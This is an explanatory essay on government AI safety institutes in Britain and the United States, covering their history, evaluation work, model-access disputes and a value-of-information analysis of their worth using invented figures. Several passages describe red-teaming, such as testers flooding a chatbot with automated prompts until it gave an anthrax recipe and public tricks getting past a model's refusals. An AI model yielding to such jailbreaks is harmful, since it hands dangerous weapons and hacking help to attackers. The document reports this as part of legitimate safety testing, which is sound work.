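# What AI safety institutes tell governments about frontier AI, and what that knowledge is worth

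## What the institutes are and what is claimed for them

An AI safety institute is a government body that tests advanced AI models and reports what it finds to the rest of government. Britain and the United States announced the first two in November 2023, and Japan, Singapore, Canada and the European Union soon followed. The British one is now the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), and the American one is best known as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Their scientists measure what the newest models can do, especially in hacking, biology and chemistry, where a model's abilities could be used as weapons. Neither institute can stop a company from releasing a model.

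Their defenders therefore justify them mainly by the information they supply. They argue that a government that has tested a model itself will make better decisions than one that relies on the maker's account or learns of a danger only after the damage is done. Critics reply that knowledge changes nothing without the authority to act on it.

### Foundings and changes of name

UK AISI grew out of the AI Safety Summit that the British government held at Bletchley Park in November 2023. The summit dealt with frontier models, meaning the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time. Mohanty and Bharadwaj (2024) write in *The Importance of AI Safety Institutes* that, until then, companies normally briefed officials on the risks of their own products. At Bletchley the companies present agreed to independent testing of their latest models, and Britain launched an institute that could do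 it. *AI Safety Institutes*, an essay on the OECD's AI policy site, quotes the institute's founding mission to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity from rapid and unexpected advances in AI". This mission concerns what the government knows and how early it knows it, whereas a regulator's would normally mention harm.

The institute began as the AI Safety Institute. On 14 February 2025 Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, changed "Safety" in its name to "Security". According to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change*, the new name reflected a focus on chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and the institute would not concentrate on bias or freedom of speech. It gained a criminal misuse team, shared with the Home Office, and closer ties to the National Cyber Security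 Centre, the government's technical authority on cyber security. Kyle also said that the institute's work would not change, and its purpose was still to build a body of evidence to "help policymakers to keep the country safe". The government has since rearranged its departments. By October 2026 the minister for AI attended cabinet, and the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026) was published in the joint names of UK AISI, the National Cyber Security Centre and the department for digital affairs.

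The American body, which has had three names, began as the US AI Safety Institute. The Commerce Department announced it on 1 November 2023 and placed it in the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for measurement and technical standards. According to Brookings' *A technical AI government agency plays a vital role* (2025), the institute signed agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic in August 2024 that gave it access to major new models before and after their release, and by the end of that year it had published evaluations of one model from each company. But its legal position was insecure. President Trump revoked his predecessor's executive order on AI in January 2025, and in March the institute still existed only on a temporary basis, with no statute establishing it.

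The US institute survived, but on 3 June 2025 the commerce secretary, Howard Lutnick, renamed it the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and gave it a new emphasis. MeriTalk's *Commerce Dept. Ditches ‘Safety’ in AISI Rebrand* reproduces the centre's list of tasks and the statement in which he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security". CAISI was to make voluntary agreements with developers, lead unclassified evaluations of abilities that could threaten national security, and assess the models of "adversary" countries, including any hidden malicious behaviour in them. It was also to defend American technology against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. So the centre's duties include measuring dangerous abilities and opposing some of the laws that foreign governments might base on such measurements.

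On 29 September 2026 Trump signed an executive order that, as Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026) explains, directs federal agencies to write "super intelligence" where they used to write "artificial intelligence", with no change of legal meaning for now. The centre therefore took its latest name, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. The tasks listed in NIST's *Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI)* match those of June 2025 almost word for word, with "SI" for "AI". CAISI is still the most useful name to remember, because the centre did most of its published work under it.

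The US centre's place in government is less settled than its tasks. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays an October 2026 report that the administration planned to bring three of the centre's senior officials closer to White House decisions on AI. In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the centre's staff had begun to report informally to a White House office. AP's *Staff at the US center for AI safety* adds that the centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research.

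### What they do and what they cannot do

The institutes' core work is pre-deployment evaluation, in which outsiders test a model before the public can use it. The AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists four subjects for evaluation. The first is misuse, which covers help with cyberattacks or with chemical and biological weapons. The second is societal impacts, including the manipulation of people's beliefs. The third is autonomous systems, where testers check whether a model can carry out long sequences of actions by itself in ways that limit human oversight. The fourth is safeguards, the measures that make a model refuse or block dangerous requests.

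Testers do much of this with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The scores let them compare one model with another or with human experts. Benchmarks are cheap and quick to run, but they do not mirror real use, and UK AISI warns against making strong claims from automated tests alone. It also has specialists spend time trying to get dangerous help out of a model, and runs controlled studies in which people attempt a task with either the model or ordinary tools such as internet search.

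Safeguards make a model's abilities harder to measure, because a model that refuses to explain a toxin may know nothing about it or a great deal. For this reason, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, developers often give CAISI versions with the safeguards weakened or removed, so that testers can measure what the model can do. Testers can also test the safeguards separately. Brookings notes that when the American institute examined an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet in 2024, publicly available tricks were enough to get answers that the model should have withheld. By May 2026 CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, some of them on unreleased models.

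A model consists of numbers, called parameters or weights, which a developer sets through training. Some developers keep the weights on their own servers and sell access. Others publish them, and anyone can then download these "open-weight" models, run them and strip out their safeguards. One example is GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026 and CAISI then assessed. No government can recall such a model once it is published, and a foreign developer has little reason to submit it for testing beforehand, but an institute can still find out what it does by testing it after release.

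Mohanty and Bharadwaj contrast the institutes with the European Union's AI Office, which performs a similar role but has legal powers under the EU's AI Act to demand information from developers and impose sanctions. UK AISI has no regulatory powers, and CAISI works through voluntary agreements with companies. The White House finalised a framework for testing frontier models in August 2026, but CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* reports that it is voluntary and that the administration has not released the text.

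UK AISI does not claim to declare models safe, and it considers the science too young for evaluations to serve as "certification". This matters for any comparison with drug approval or crash tests, because a government that wanted to make release depend on passing a test would first need a test that could show a model was safe.

### The informational defence

UK AISI gives several reasons for independent testing, among them better products and a stronger science of evaluation. The one that concerns governments directly is "government preparedness and awareness": officials come to understand emerging risks and, through repeated tests, can revise their response as models change. NIST gives a similar purpose for CAISI's agreements, which support "a clear understanding in government of AI capabilities", alongside information-sharing and voluntary improvements to products. A common short name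 for this is situational awareness, here a government's up-to-date knowledge of what AI models can do and where they are heading. (Researchers also use the phrase for a model's awareness that someone is testing it, which is a different matter.)

The defence has three parts, and they can succeed or fail separately.

Most accounts of the institutes' value put independent knowledge first. A developer has a commercial interest in making its model look good, and it chooses which tests to publish. A public body can check the developer's claims and decide for itself which risks to examine. It can also draw on intelligence about who might misuse a model and how, which a company rarely has and a private testing firm may not be allowed to see. CAISI's agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI therefore allow for testing in classified settings, and a taskforce of national-security specialists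 from across the government gives feedback on the evaluations.

The institutes also give governments staff who can interpret test results. A score on a cyber benchmark means little to a minister unless someone can explain what an attacker could do with a model that reaches it. People who run such tests can also advise on questions that no test covers, such as whether a draft law makes technical sense or whether a company's account of an accident is plausible. This benefit is hard to measure because good advice given in a meeting is seldom written down.

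The remaining part is a channel for warning. An institute inside government shortens a finding's route from the laboratory to someone who can act on it. For example, Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, told Parliament on 7 September 2026 that in UK AISI's tests the length of cyber tasks that frontier models could reliably complete had doubled every five months since late 2024, and that most recent models had substantially exceeded the trend (Narayan, 2026, *Artificial intelligence update*). It is harder to tell whether the figure changed what the government did.

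The fullest early statement of these ideas is Whittlestone and Clark's *Why and How Governments Should Monitor AI Development* (2021), which predates both institutes by two years. It points out that facial recognition, deepfakes and biased software reached the market before governments had thought about them. Whittlestone and Clark argued that one cause was a lack of detailed, timely information, and that officials' attempts to fill the gap by convening experts were too slow and haphazard. Since AI researchers constantly publish scores, datasets and figures on computing power, they argued, governments could collect and interpret figures about AI much as they already use inflation statistics to steer the economy and traffic counts to plan roads.

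Whittlestone and Clark divided the job into measurement and monitoring. They defined measurement as gathering information that reduces uncertainty about something, and monitoring as repeating the measurement over time to detect changes. If monitoring showed that AI for attacking computer systems was improving much faster than AI for defending them, a government could fund defence before the gap did harm. They wanted governments to do the central part of this work in-house, for reasons close to those later given in defence of the institutes. Measurements would address policymakers' actual questions, the public sector would gain people who understood the technology, and governments would depend less on outsiders.

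Clark had an interest in the matter because he worked at Anthropic, whose models the institutes now test, though the proposal would have subjected companies like his to more scrutiny. Whittlestone and Clark imagined governments testing products that any customer could buy, and said explicitly that they were not calling for privileged access to companies' internal work. The institutes have gone further in one respect, by evaluating models before deployment, which depends on privileged access that a company can withhold.

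In another respect the institutes do less, because Britain and the United States built much of the measuring apparatus but gave the institutes that run it no rules to enforce. The paper distinguishes information, which improves a government's own decisions, from influence over what developers do. Some of that influence needs no law, since an official ranking can shame developers whose products do badly. But the first use the paper lists for the new measurements is checking whether deployed systems comply with regulation, such as the EU's planned AI law.

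### The case against, and what would settle it

In *Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, a speech of 12 October, Narayan (2026) recalled that Parliament's laws to protect children in factories achieved little until 1833, when the state created an inspectorate, at first with four inspectors. He concluded that laws need institutions with expertise. That is a fair lesson, but the inspectors of 1833 had a factory law to enforce, while UK AISI has expertise but no equivalent law. In the same speech, Narayan could only urge developers not to release a system whose risks they could not control.

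Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body on data and AI, said in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the measures he announced that day gave regulators no new power, had no timetable and placed "no obligation on AI developers". She was criticising the whole package rather than UK AISI, but her complaint also applies to a testing body, whose findings are only advice if developers may ignore them. Taylor (2026) raised similar doubts in the parliamentary press, asking in *The UK's AI Security Institute* whether the institute was still fit for purpose as calls for regulation grew. In Washington, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation welcomed the creation of CAISI but said lawmakers had to give it "sufficient resources and authority".

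Another version of the objection accepts that information is valuable. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that they must track capabilities to know when to step in. Otherwise, a company could train and release a catastrophically dangerous model before officials knew it existed. The paper's minimum, however, is mandatory reporting of capabilities and incidents, with legal protection for whistleblowers. On this view, a government needs authority both to act on what it learns and to be sure of learning it. ANI's *Build machines that serve us* gives a real example of the second need, quoting a UK AISI letter of September 2026 confirming that Anthropic had given no organisation outside the United States access to its Mythos 5.1 model.

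Governments make many decisions about AI that require no power over its developers, so the claim that knowledge without authority changes nothing is too strong if taken literally. They can repair their own computer systems, stockpile medicines, draft laws where none exist, or decide which software their agencies buy. NIST notes that CAISI has an agreement to support the evaluation of AI in federal purchasing. The more serious version of the claim is that such decisions are secondary. If the danger lies in the release of a model, or in its use inside the company that built it, then the company makes the decision that matters, and the government has no power over that decision, however well informed it is.

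The informational defence succeeds only if four things are true. The institutes must learn something that officials would not have learned as soon, or believed as readily, from the companies, the press or private testers. The finding must reach someone with the power to act while there is still time. That person must then decide differently because of it, and the decision must make enough difference to justify the cost of the testing.

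The critics also need to show either that one of these links usually fails or that the decisions that result when every link holds are trivial compared with those a regulator could make. A company's release of a dangerous model after an institute tested it would not be enough, because the institutes never had the power to prevent a release. Better evidence would be a case in which officials received an institute's finding in time to act, had lawful means to reduce the harm, and did not use them.

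## How to estimate what an institute's information is worth

The informational defence holds that findings lead to better decisions. Decision theory, the study of how to choose under uncertainty, has a standard measure of this benefit, called the value of information. It is how much better a decision-maker can expect a decision to turn out with the information than without it.

Ronald Howard, an engineering professor at Stanford, set out the method in "Information Value Theory", a 1966 paper reprinted in *Readings on the Principles and Applications of Decision Analysis* (Howard and Matheson 1984). He wanted a measure of information that took account of consequences. He objected that the mathematical theory of communication measures a message only by how improbable it was, so the news that you have lost all your money on the stock market contains as much information as the news that supper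 is whale steak, if the two were equally likely.

### The method and its formulas

To estimate the value of an institute's information, an analyst first lists the actions open to the government and estimates how each would turn out in each situation that might be the true one. The analyst weights those results by the probability of each situation to find the best action without new information. Next, the analyst finds the best action for each possible finding, given that finding, and averages the expected results of those actions, weighted by how likely each finding is. The value of the information is this average minus the expected result of the original best action.

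In symbols, let *a* be an action, *s* a possible state of the world, p(s) the probability of that state, and U(a, s) the result of taking the action in that state. Without information, the government picks the single action with the best average result:

V₀ = maxₐ Σₛ p(s) U(a, s)

Perfect information would let it pick the best action for each state separately:

Value of perfect information = Σₛ p(s) maxₐ U(a, s) − V₀

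A real test gives a result *m* that may be wrong. It shifts the probability of each state from p(s) to p(s | m), the probability of that state given the result, and the government picks the best action for each result:

Value of imperfect information = Σₘ p(m) maxₐ Σₛ p(s | m) U(a, s) − V₀

An imperfect test can never be worth more than perfect information. Howard therefore used the value of an imaginary clairvoyant's answer as the upper limit on what to pay for a test. If that answer would be worth £1m, nobody should pay more than £1m for a survey on the same question.

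Even a perfect test of a model's abilities would leave some things unknown, such as whether criminals will use the model and how well their targets' defences will hold. The upper limit on the test's value is therefore what health economists, who use these methods to decide which medical research to fund, call the "expected value of partial perfect information". *A guide to value of information methods for prioritising research* defines this as the most that anyone could expect to gain from further research on one unknown among several.

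In Howard's example, a company bidding for a contract was unsure of its own costs and of its competitors' lowest bid. The range of possible competing bids was twice as wide as the range of possible costs, but learning the lowest competing bid was worth 27 times as much as learning the costs, because the company could use it to control whether it won. The value of a fact therefore depends only partly on how uncertain someone was before learning it, and also on what they can do with it. Howard also found that learning both facts was worth slightly more than the sum of their separate values. Information about a model's abilities and its safeguards may also be worth more together, since a government that knows how dangerous a model could be will want to know how easily a user can get past its refusals.

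Intelligence agencies have faced similar questions. Oldham's *A Value for Information*, an article the CIA has since released, asks whether knowing the exact number of Soviet long-range missiles was worth more than knowing the exact number of Soviet interceptors built to shoot down incoming missiles. Oldham proposed a method for answering such questions because the answers affected which intelligence-collection systems to buy. An institute with limited staff faces the same kind of choice when it decides whether to test a model's hacking or chemistry skills.

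### A worked example

Every figure in this example, and in the later variations on it, is invented.

Suppose a new frontier model may make it much easier to attack computer networks, and officials put the probability at 20%. The government can spend £50m hardening public-sector networks, which would prevent £200m of losses if the change is real and none if it is not. The programme would therefore gain £150m in the first case and lose £50m in the second, so its expected value is 0.2 × £150m − 0.8 × £50m, or −£10m. Doing nothing has a value of zero, so without further information the government does nothing. The programme would break even at a probability of 25%, because £50m is a quarter of £200m.

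Perfect information would let the government harden its networks only when the change was real. The change is real a fifth of the time, and hardening then gains £150m, so perfect information is worth £30m.

Suppose that an institute's test detects a real change 80% of the time and gives a false alarm 10% of the time when there is no change. The chance of a correct alarm is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16, and the chance of a false alarm is 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08. After an alarm, the probability that the change is real is two-thirds, well above 25%, so the government should act. After an all-clear, it is about 5%, so the government should not act. The test is worth 0.16 × £150m − 0.08 × £50m = £20m.

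Without the institute, the government would still have the developer's report on its own tests of the model. Suppose that report detects a real change 70% of the time and gives false alarms 30% of the time. The same calculation gives 0.14 × £150m − 0.24 × £50m, or £9m. An alarm from the developer would raise the probability of a real change to only about 37%, but that would be enough to justify the programme.

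| Source of information (all figures invented) | Detects a real change | False alarms | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | £0 |
| Developer's report | 70% | 30% | £9m |
| Institute's test | 80% | 10% | £20m |
| Perfect information | 100% | 0% | £30m |

The institute therefore adds £11m, and crediting it with the full £20m would nearly double its contribution. Giving ministers both reports would not raise the total in this case if the reports' errors are independent, because ministers should follow the institute whenever the two reports disagree, so the developer's report would not affect the decision.

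Of the £11m, £3m comes from catching real dangers that the developer would have missed, and £8m from avoiding unnecessary hardening programmes. Other figures would give a different split, but a developer can exaggerate a model's power to impress customers or play it down to avoid scrutiny, and correcting either error is useful. Judging an institute only by the dangers it finds leaves out the savings from avoiding unnecessary work.

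The developer's report is also the hardest part of the example to estimate. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes one developer's promise to inform governments, and marks it down because the company decides what information to share. The company says it "aims" to share relevant information, and only if it judges that a model poses a serious, unmitigated risk. A government that hears nothing from this company cannot tell whether the model lacks the ability or the company believes it has controlled the risk. Officials may also have other sources, such as private testers and their own intelligence agencies, and the better those sources are, the less an institute adds.

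### Uptake

So far the example has assumed that ministers do what the findings recommend. Suppose instead that they heed the institute half the time and otherwise follow the developer's report. The expected gain is then halfway between £20m and £9m, which is £14.5m, and the institute adds £5.5m instead of £11m. In general:

Value added = uptake × (value of the institute's finding − value of the next best source)

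Uptake here is the probability that a decision-maker hears a finding and acts on it. Medicine has a similar problem with uptake, since doctors may not use a treatment even after a trial proves that it works. According to *What methods are currently available for incorporating implementation considerations*, Fenwick and colleagues were the first to weigh the value of more research against the value of getting existing results into use. They compared four situations, combining perfect or current information with perfect or current use of it.

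In the invented example, suppose ministers heed the institute's existing test half the time. Making the test infallible, without changing how often ministers heed it, would add £5m in value. Persuading them to heed the existing test every time would add £5.5m. An institute in this position should therefore spend its next pound on persuading ministers, unless improving the test is much cheaper.

A worthwhile treatment can lose value because its uptake is slow, low or delayed. *Subcategorizing the Expected Value of Perfect Implementation to Identify When and Where* (Johannesen, Janzon and colleagues, 2020) separates these losses so that health services can see which is largest. The distinction also applies to government, since a department that ignores half the findings it receives needs a different remedy from one that accepts them all six months late.

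The institutes' lack of legal power also reduces the value of their information by lowering uptake, the probability that the developer heeds a finding. Because an institute cannot block a release, the decision stays with the developer. The power to block would make a bad result more likely to stop a release, though it would not make the test more accurate. Suppose that better information about whether to delay a release would be worth £11m if the decision always followed it. If developers heed the institute one time in ten, its test adds £1.1m. If a regulator with the power to block releases would act on the findings nine times in ten, the same test would add £9.9m.

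Uptake may be close to zero for delaying a release, which only the company can do, and high for hardening the government's own networks. An estimate therefore needs a separate figure for each kind of decision, because an average would hide the difference. More authority to act on a test's results also increases the effect of the test's mistakes, as well as its correct findings. If a regulator blocked every model that failed an unreliable test, each false alarm would harm the developer and its customers.

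### When a finding is worth nothing

Information has no value for a decision if no possible result would change the choice, even if the test is accurate and its subject alarming. In the example, if officials initially thought the step change less than 4% likely, even an alarm from the institute would leave the probability below the 25% at which hardening the networks is worthwhile. If they thought it more than 60% likely, they would harden the networks even after an all-clear.

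An evaluation can be valuable even if the government carries on as before, because its value is an average over all the results it might have given. The institute in the example reports an all-clear 76% of the time, and ministers then do nothing, as they would have done without the test. The test was still worth £20m when they commissioned it. A critic who claims it was worth nothing would have to show that an alarm would not have changed ministers' minds either.

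A finding also loses value if it arrives late, even when there is still time to act on it. Suppose the institute's finding arrives after half of the £200m loss has happened, so the £50m programme can avert only £100m. The test is then worth £4m, less than the developer's cruder report would have been worth on time. Toxicologists face the same trade-off between accuracy and speed when they choose how to test a chemical. *A value of information framework for assessing the trade-offs associated with uncertainty* compares tests by their duration, cost and accuracy, and includes perfect, immediate information as a benchmark. For an institute, a rough result before a model's release can be worth more than a thorough report three months after it.

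A finding is also worthless if the decision-maker already knows it. An institute that repeats a developer's tests and gets the same answers may still add something if ministers had not believed the developer. In that case, it has increased uptake of the finding and should not claim credit for discovering it.

### When a finding does harm

In the basic theory, the value of information is never negative, because someone who looks before choosing can always ignore what he saw. The statistician I. J. Good gave a proof of this in 1967, and *Don't Look Now*, by Ahmed and Salow, explains it with an analogy. A national government that may set a separate tax regime for each American state can always do at least as well as with one regime for the whole country, because it could choose the same regime everywhere.

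The proof assumes that looking takes no time, money or anything else of value, and that it doesn't affect any event on which the success of the choice depends. It also assumes that the person revises his probabilities correctly and then chooses the action with the best expected result. Governments can break all of these assumptions. Ahmed and Salow argue that the theorem may fail even for a perfectly rational person if his observations are inexact in certain ways.

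False reassurance comes from revising probabilities incorrectly. Ahmed and Salow cite earlier work showing that information can hurt people who take signals at face value or engage in wishful thinking. Suppose officials in the example instead start with a probability of 0.3. Hardening the networks then has an expected value of £10m, so the government would do it without any test. Suppose also that the testers had too little time with the model, so their test catches a real change only 20% of the time, with the same 10% false-alarm rate. An all-clear then lowers the probability only to about 28%, and ministers who understood this would go ahead with the programme. Ministers who took the all-clear at face value would cancel it. Their expected gain would fall to £5.5m, so the test would cost the country £4.5m, plus the testers' salaries.

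Leaks violate the condition that gathering information must not affect events. A report on what a model can do to public networks helps attackers as well as defenders. If there were a 5% chance of a leak that caused £100m of damage, the expected cost would be £5m, nearly cancelling the £5.5m that the institute added at half uptake. Keeping the report secret reduces this risk, but fewer people can then act on the finding.

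Information can do harm even without a leak, because other people react to what a government knows or is about to learn. *Value of information in noncooperative games* (2014) studies situations where each participant's result depends on the others' choices. It proves that, in general, a little more information can have negative value in any such game, unless there are prior limits on how the game may change. For example, a developer that expects an embarrassing result might stop cooperating and leave officials knowing less than before.

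The harm from political misuse is harder to estimate. A minister who has already decided to do nothing can quote an all-clear on chemical weapons as if it covered hacking too, or commission another evaluation to put off a decision. Either way, the institute's work makes a bad choice easier to defend. The estimate should include this loss if the minister would have had to act had the institute's work not been available, but not if he would have found another excuse.

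### The value of having a team ready

An institute also has some value before anyone knows which questions it will need to answer. Economists call this option value, the worth of being able to do something later without committing to it now. Howard thought his theory applied to founding a research laboratory as much as to testing light bulbs, and a standing team of testers is that kind of laboratory.

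Suppose, again with invented figures, that in half of all years a model appears that requires a decision like the one in the example, and that testing it would add £11m and cost £3m. A government that committed to a test every year would expect to gain £2.5m a year. A government with a team on hand could test only when the decision arose, and would expect to gain £4m a year. The £1.5m difference is the value of being able to wait. A government with no team would gain nothing if the decision had passed by the time it hired one. In that case, £4m is the most it should pay each year to keep a team in place, on top of the £3m for each test.

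The value of a standing team depends almost entirely on how quickly a government needs it. If decisions could wait two years, the government could hire people when it needed them, and a standing team would be worth little. Decisions about cyber security seem unlikely to be able to wait that long. If the length of cyber tasks that models can complete continued to double every five months, the rate Narayan reported to Parliament, a team that took two years to assemble would face models able to complete tasks more than 25 times as long as when the government decided to create it.

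Option value is easy to abuse, because any public body can say that it might be needed one day. It is also easy to count twice, because it consists of the expected value of future decisions, which an estimate may already include. And it depends on uptake, since a team that ministers will not listen to in an emergency gives them no useful option.

### When nobody knows the probabilities

These calculations all start from a probability of 0.2, and a sceptic will ask how anyone could arrive at that number. Regulators face similar difficulties. Sunstein (2014), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis*, describes regulators whose estimates of costs and benefits span a wide range and who may be unable to say how likely each point in the range is. *Unquantified Benefits* (2016) notes that American regulators often refuse to put a money value on a rule's benefits, and mentions an eight-volume government study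 of mercury from 1997 that did not include one. Sinden (2019), in *The Problem of Unquantified Benefits*, quotes official guidance that cost-benefit analysis can mislead when important effects have no price.

The next table repeats the example with different starting probabilities to show how much the unknown number matters.

| Initial probability of a step change (all figures invented) | Developer's report | Institute's test | Institute adds |
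|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | £0 | £0 | £0 |
| 5% | £0 | £1.25m | £1.25m |
| 10% | £0 | £7.5m | £7.5m |
| 20% | £9m | £20m | £11m |
| 40% | £3m | £15m | £12m |
| 50% | £0 | £7.5m | £7.5m |
| 70% | £0 | £0 | £0 |

Two officials who put the probability at 10% and 50% disagree strongly about the danger, but they agree that the test adds £7.5m. For anyone between them it adds more, up to about £12m. The value falls outside that range, and is zero for anyone who puts the probability below 4% or above 60%. The test's accuracy also affects its value directly, and there is no comparable way to estimate that value without knowing the accuracy.

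The other reply is break-even analysis, which turns the question round. Instead of estimating the benefit, it asks how large the benefit would have to be to cover the cost, and leaves the reader to judge whether that is plausible. According to *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis*, the Office of Management and Budget, which oversees American regulation from the White House, strongly recommends that agencies report such figures, under the name of threshold analysis. For an institute, the condition is:

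Decisions per year × uptake × gain per decision ≥ annual budget

An institute with an annual budget of £55m (an invented figure that readers can replace with a real one) would have to inform five decisions a year to cover its cost, if each were like the one in the example, where its test adds £11m, and ministers always listened. If they listened half the time, it would have to inform ten. If the institute mattered only once a decade, and ministers then had an even chance of listening, its finding would have to be worth £1.1bn more than the next best source.

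Small gains can also cover a budget if they recur often enough. *Value of Information Analysis Applied to the Economic Evaluation of Interventions* put the value of perfect information about rival programmes for juvenile delinquents at €46,000 per adolescent, or about €176m for the 3,820 who were eligible. The value of a finding about software that thousands of public offices might buy could add up in the same way, even if a wrong choice cost each office little.

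A break-even figure has to be compared with something, and the method has critics on this point. *Uneasy Case for Breakeven Analysis* describes Sunstein, the method's best-known advocate, as more enthusiastic about it than official policy is. He proposed taking limits from benefits that regulators have already priced. For example, the value that American agencies put on preventing one death, then about $9m, might serve as an upper limit on the value of preventing a nonfatal harm. The recorded cost of past cyberattacks could serve the same purpose for an institute's work on hacking.

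No such comparison exists for an unprecedented catastrophe, and the break-even test becomes too easy to pass. If the loss to be avoided is £1 trillion, a £55m institute breaks even by lowering the yearly probability of that loss by about one in 18,000. Nobody could verify that reduction, and the same argument would justify almost any budget for almost any body that claimed to reduce the risk. The argument may be correct, but a finance ministry can't use it to tell a good institute from a useless one.

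Break-even analysis is more informative about ordinary decisions, because there it yields a prediction. In the worked example, the institute and the developer recommend different actions in roughly one case out of three if their errors are independent. An institute that broke even by informing ten such decisions a year, at half uptake, would change between one and two of them. A count of completed evaluations, such as CAISI's figure of more than 40, does not show whether this is happening. Checking it requires knowing how many decisions were still open when a finding arrived, and how many of those then changed.

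## Getting access to models and staff who can test them

Neither UK AISI nor CAISI can demand access to an unreleased model, so the developer must agree before they can test it and report to their governments. Even with access, they need a version of the model suited to the test, enough computing power to run the test properly, a secure place to work, and staff who know how to bring out the model's capabilities.

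### What a test needs

If a developer gives testers only the version of a model that the public will get, they must break its safeguards before they can find out whether it could guide someone through making a biological weapon. A New York Times report of May 2026, carried by The Indian Express, describes how a team at UK AISI does this. When a chatbot declined to list the ingredients for anthrax, the team used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a recipe. The team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot.

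Such attacks test safeguards well, but they are a poor way to measure what a model can do. The answers a team extracts may fall short of the model's best, and extracting them uses up the limited time before release. Testing a version with reduced safeguards avoids both problems, but only the developer can supply one if it keeps the model's weights private.

Computing power also affects test results. MLex reports UK AISI's argument that cheaper evaluations may lead developers and policymakers to underestimate a model, and so distort decisions about its risks and release. The institute has an interest in making this argument, which also supports a bigger budget. But completing a task proves that a model can do it, however little computing power was used, while a model that fails might have succeeded with more. Testers who are short of computing power will therefore tend to err towards reassurance.

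AI safety institutes need secure facilities because an unreleased model without safeguards would be dangerous if malicious people obtained it, and because some tests draw on secret knowledge of weapons. CAISI's agreements allow for classified testing, and UK AISI works with the intelligence agencies and recruits some of its staff from them.

According to the New York Times report, UK AISI's researchers receive no information about how developers train the leading models. They can measure what a finished model does, but they would have to rely on the developer to tell them, for example, whether its training data included their test questions.

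### What the agreements give and what a developer can refuse

CAISI's May 2026 agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI provide for research and for evaluations before and after release. NIST said in its announcement that CAISI had also renegotiated its earlier partnerships to fit the commerce secretary's instructions and the administration's AI Action Plan. Developers "frequently" supply models with reduced or removed safeguards, which implies that they sometimes don't. The announcement mentions no duty to hand over any particular model, no minimum time for testing and no penalty for refusing.

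CAISI's count of more than 40 completed evaluations comes from the same announcement. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a written answer to Parliament in October 2025, Narayan said that UK AISI had tested over 30 models since November 2023. A count of evaluations can't be compared directly with a count of models, because one model can be evaluated several times. Both totals include work done after release, when testing an open-weight model needs nobody's permission, so neither measures how much access developers are giving.

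Later in May, the Commerce Department removed the section describing the three agreements from its website without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*. This made the agreements harder for outsiders to check, though copies of the announcement survive on press-release services. Two people familiar with CAISI's work told Transformer that it was still testing frontier models in July, so the removal doesn't show that the agreements had lapsed.

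Britain's arrangements are also voluntary, and the government says little about them. In January 2026, an MP asked whether OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Meta had given UK AISI the same early access to their latest models as Google DeepMind had given to Gemini 3. Narayan (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence*, replied that the government "does not give a running commentary" on the models being tested.

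So a developer can refuse to provide the model itself, the version with reduced safeguards, the details of its training, or enough time to test it properly. But companies have had reasons to cooperate. They get experts who try hard to break their products, and Narayan told Parliament in March 2026 that, before releasing their models, companies such as OpenAI and Anthropic had fixed many vulnerabilities that UK AISI found. They may also hope to avoid stricter rules. eWeek's *UK Weighs Statutory AI Pre-Deployment Testing Amid Agent Security Incidents* reports that when Narayan defended voluntary testing in August, he declined to rule out a law requiring it.

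### How Britain lost and regained access

In April 2026, UK AISI was the only government organisation outside the United States to receive Mythos, a model Anthropic had kept from the public because of its hacking abilities. By September, UK AISI had lost that position, at least with Anthropic.

In June, the US government had blocked foreign users from Anthropic's most advanced models. The block lasted nearly three weeks, according to NDTV's *Trump's AI Chief Resigns After Just Three Months*. A white paper described in the University of Surrey's *Frontier AI access is a growing national security question for the UK* (2026) argued that Washington had now shown it could withdraw powerful models by decree. The paper was about Britain's critical infrastructure, but such a decree could also shut out British testers.

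Anthropic launched Mythos 5.1 on 1 September for approved organisations in the United States, but did not give UK AISI access. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* says this was the first time Anthropic had left the institute out of its pre-release evaluations. British officials told the Financial Times they feared a "wider protectionist shift" among American companies. Anthropic said in its launch post, relayed in Greek by Enikos' *ΗΠΑ*, that it was working with the US government to extend access to more partners, at home and abroad, as soon as possible.

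A fuller explanation came later that month, during the United Nations General Assembly, when Politico reported that the White House's Office of the National Cyber Director had asked OpenAI and Anthropic not to give UK AISI their newest models until the US government had tested them. A senior American official, quoted in Mint's *White House wants US government review of OpenAI, Anthropic’s new AI models*, said that Washington wanted to secure American systems before sharing the models with partners, and that "this has been our policy with every new frontier model". A British official confirmed the request to Bloomberg, whose report appears in Business Standard's *Donald Trump tells OpenAI, Anthropic to withhold models from UK agency*. OpenAI and Anthropic declined to comment.

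UK AISI probably lost only some of its access. Its director, Henry de Zoete, wrote to a parliamentary committee in September that the institute had tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its release. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* linked the White House request to the models the two companies launched on 22 September, including Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Sol. Neither company confirmed withholding them from Britain, and ministers never said that the institute had lost access more widely.

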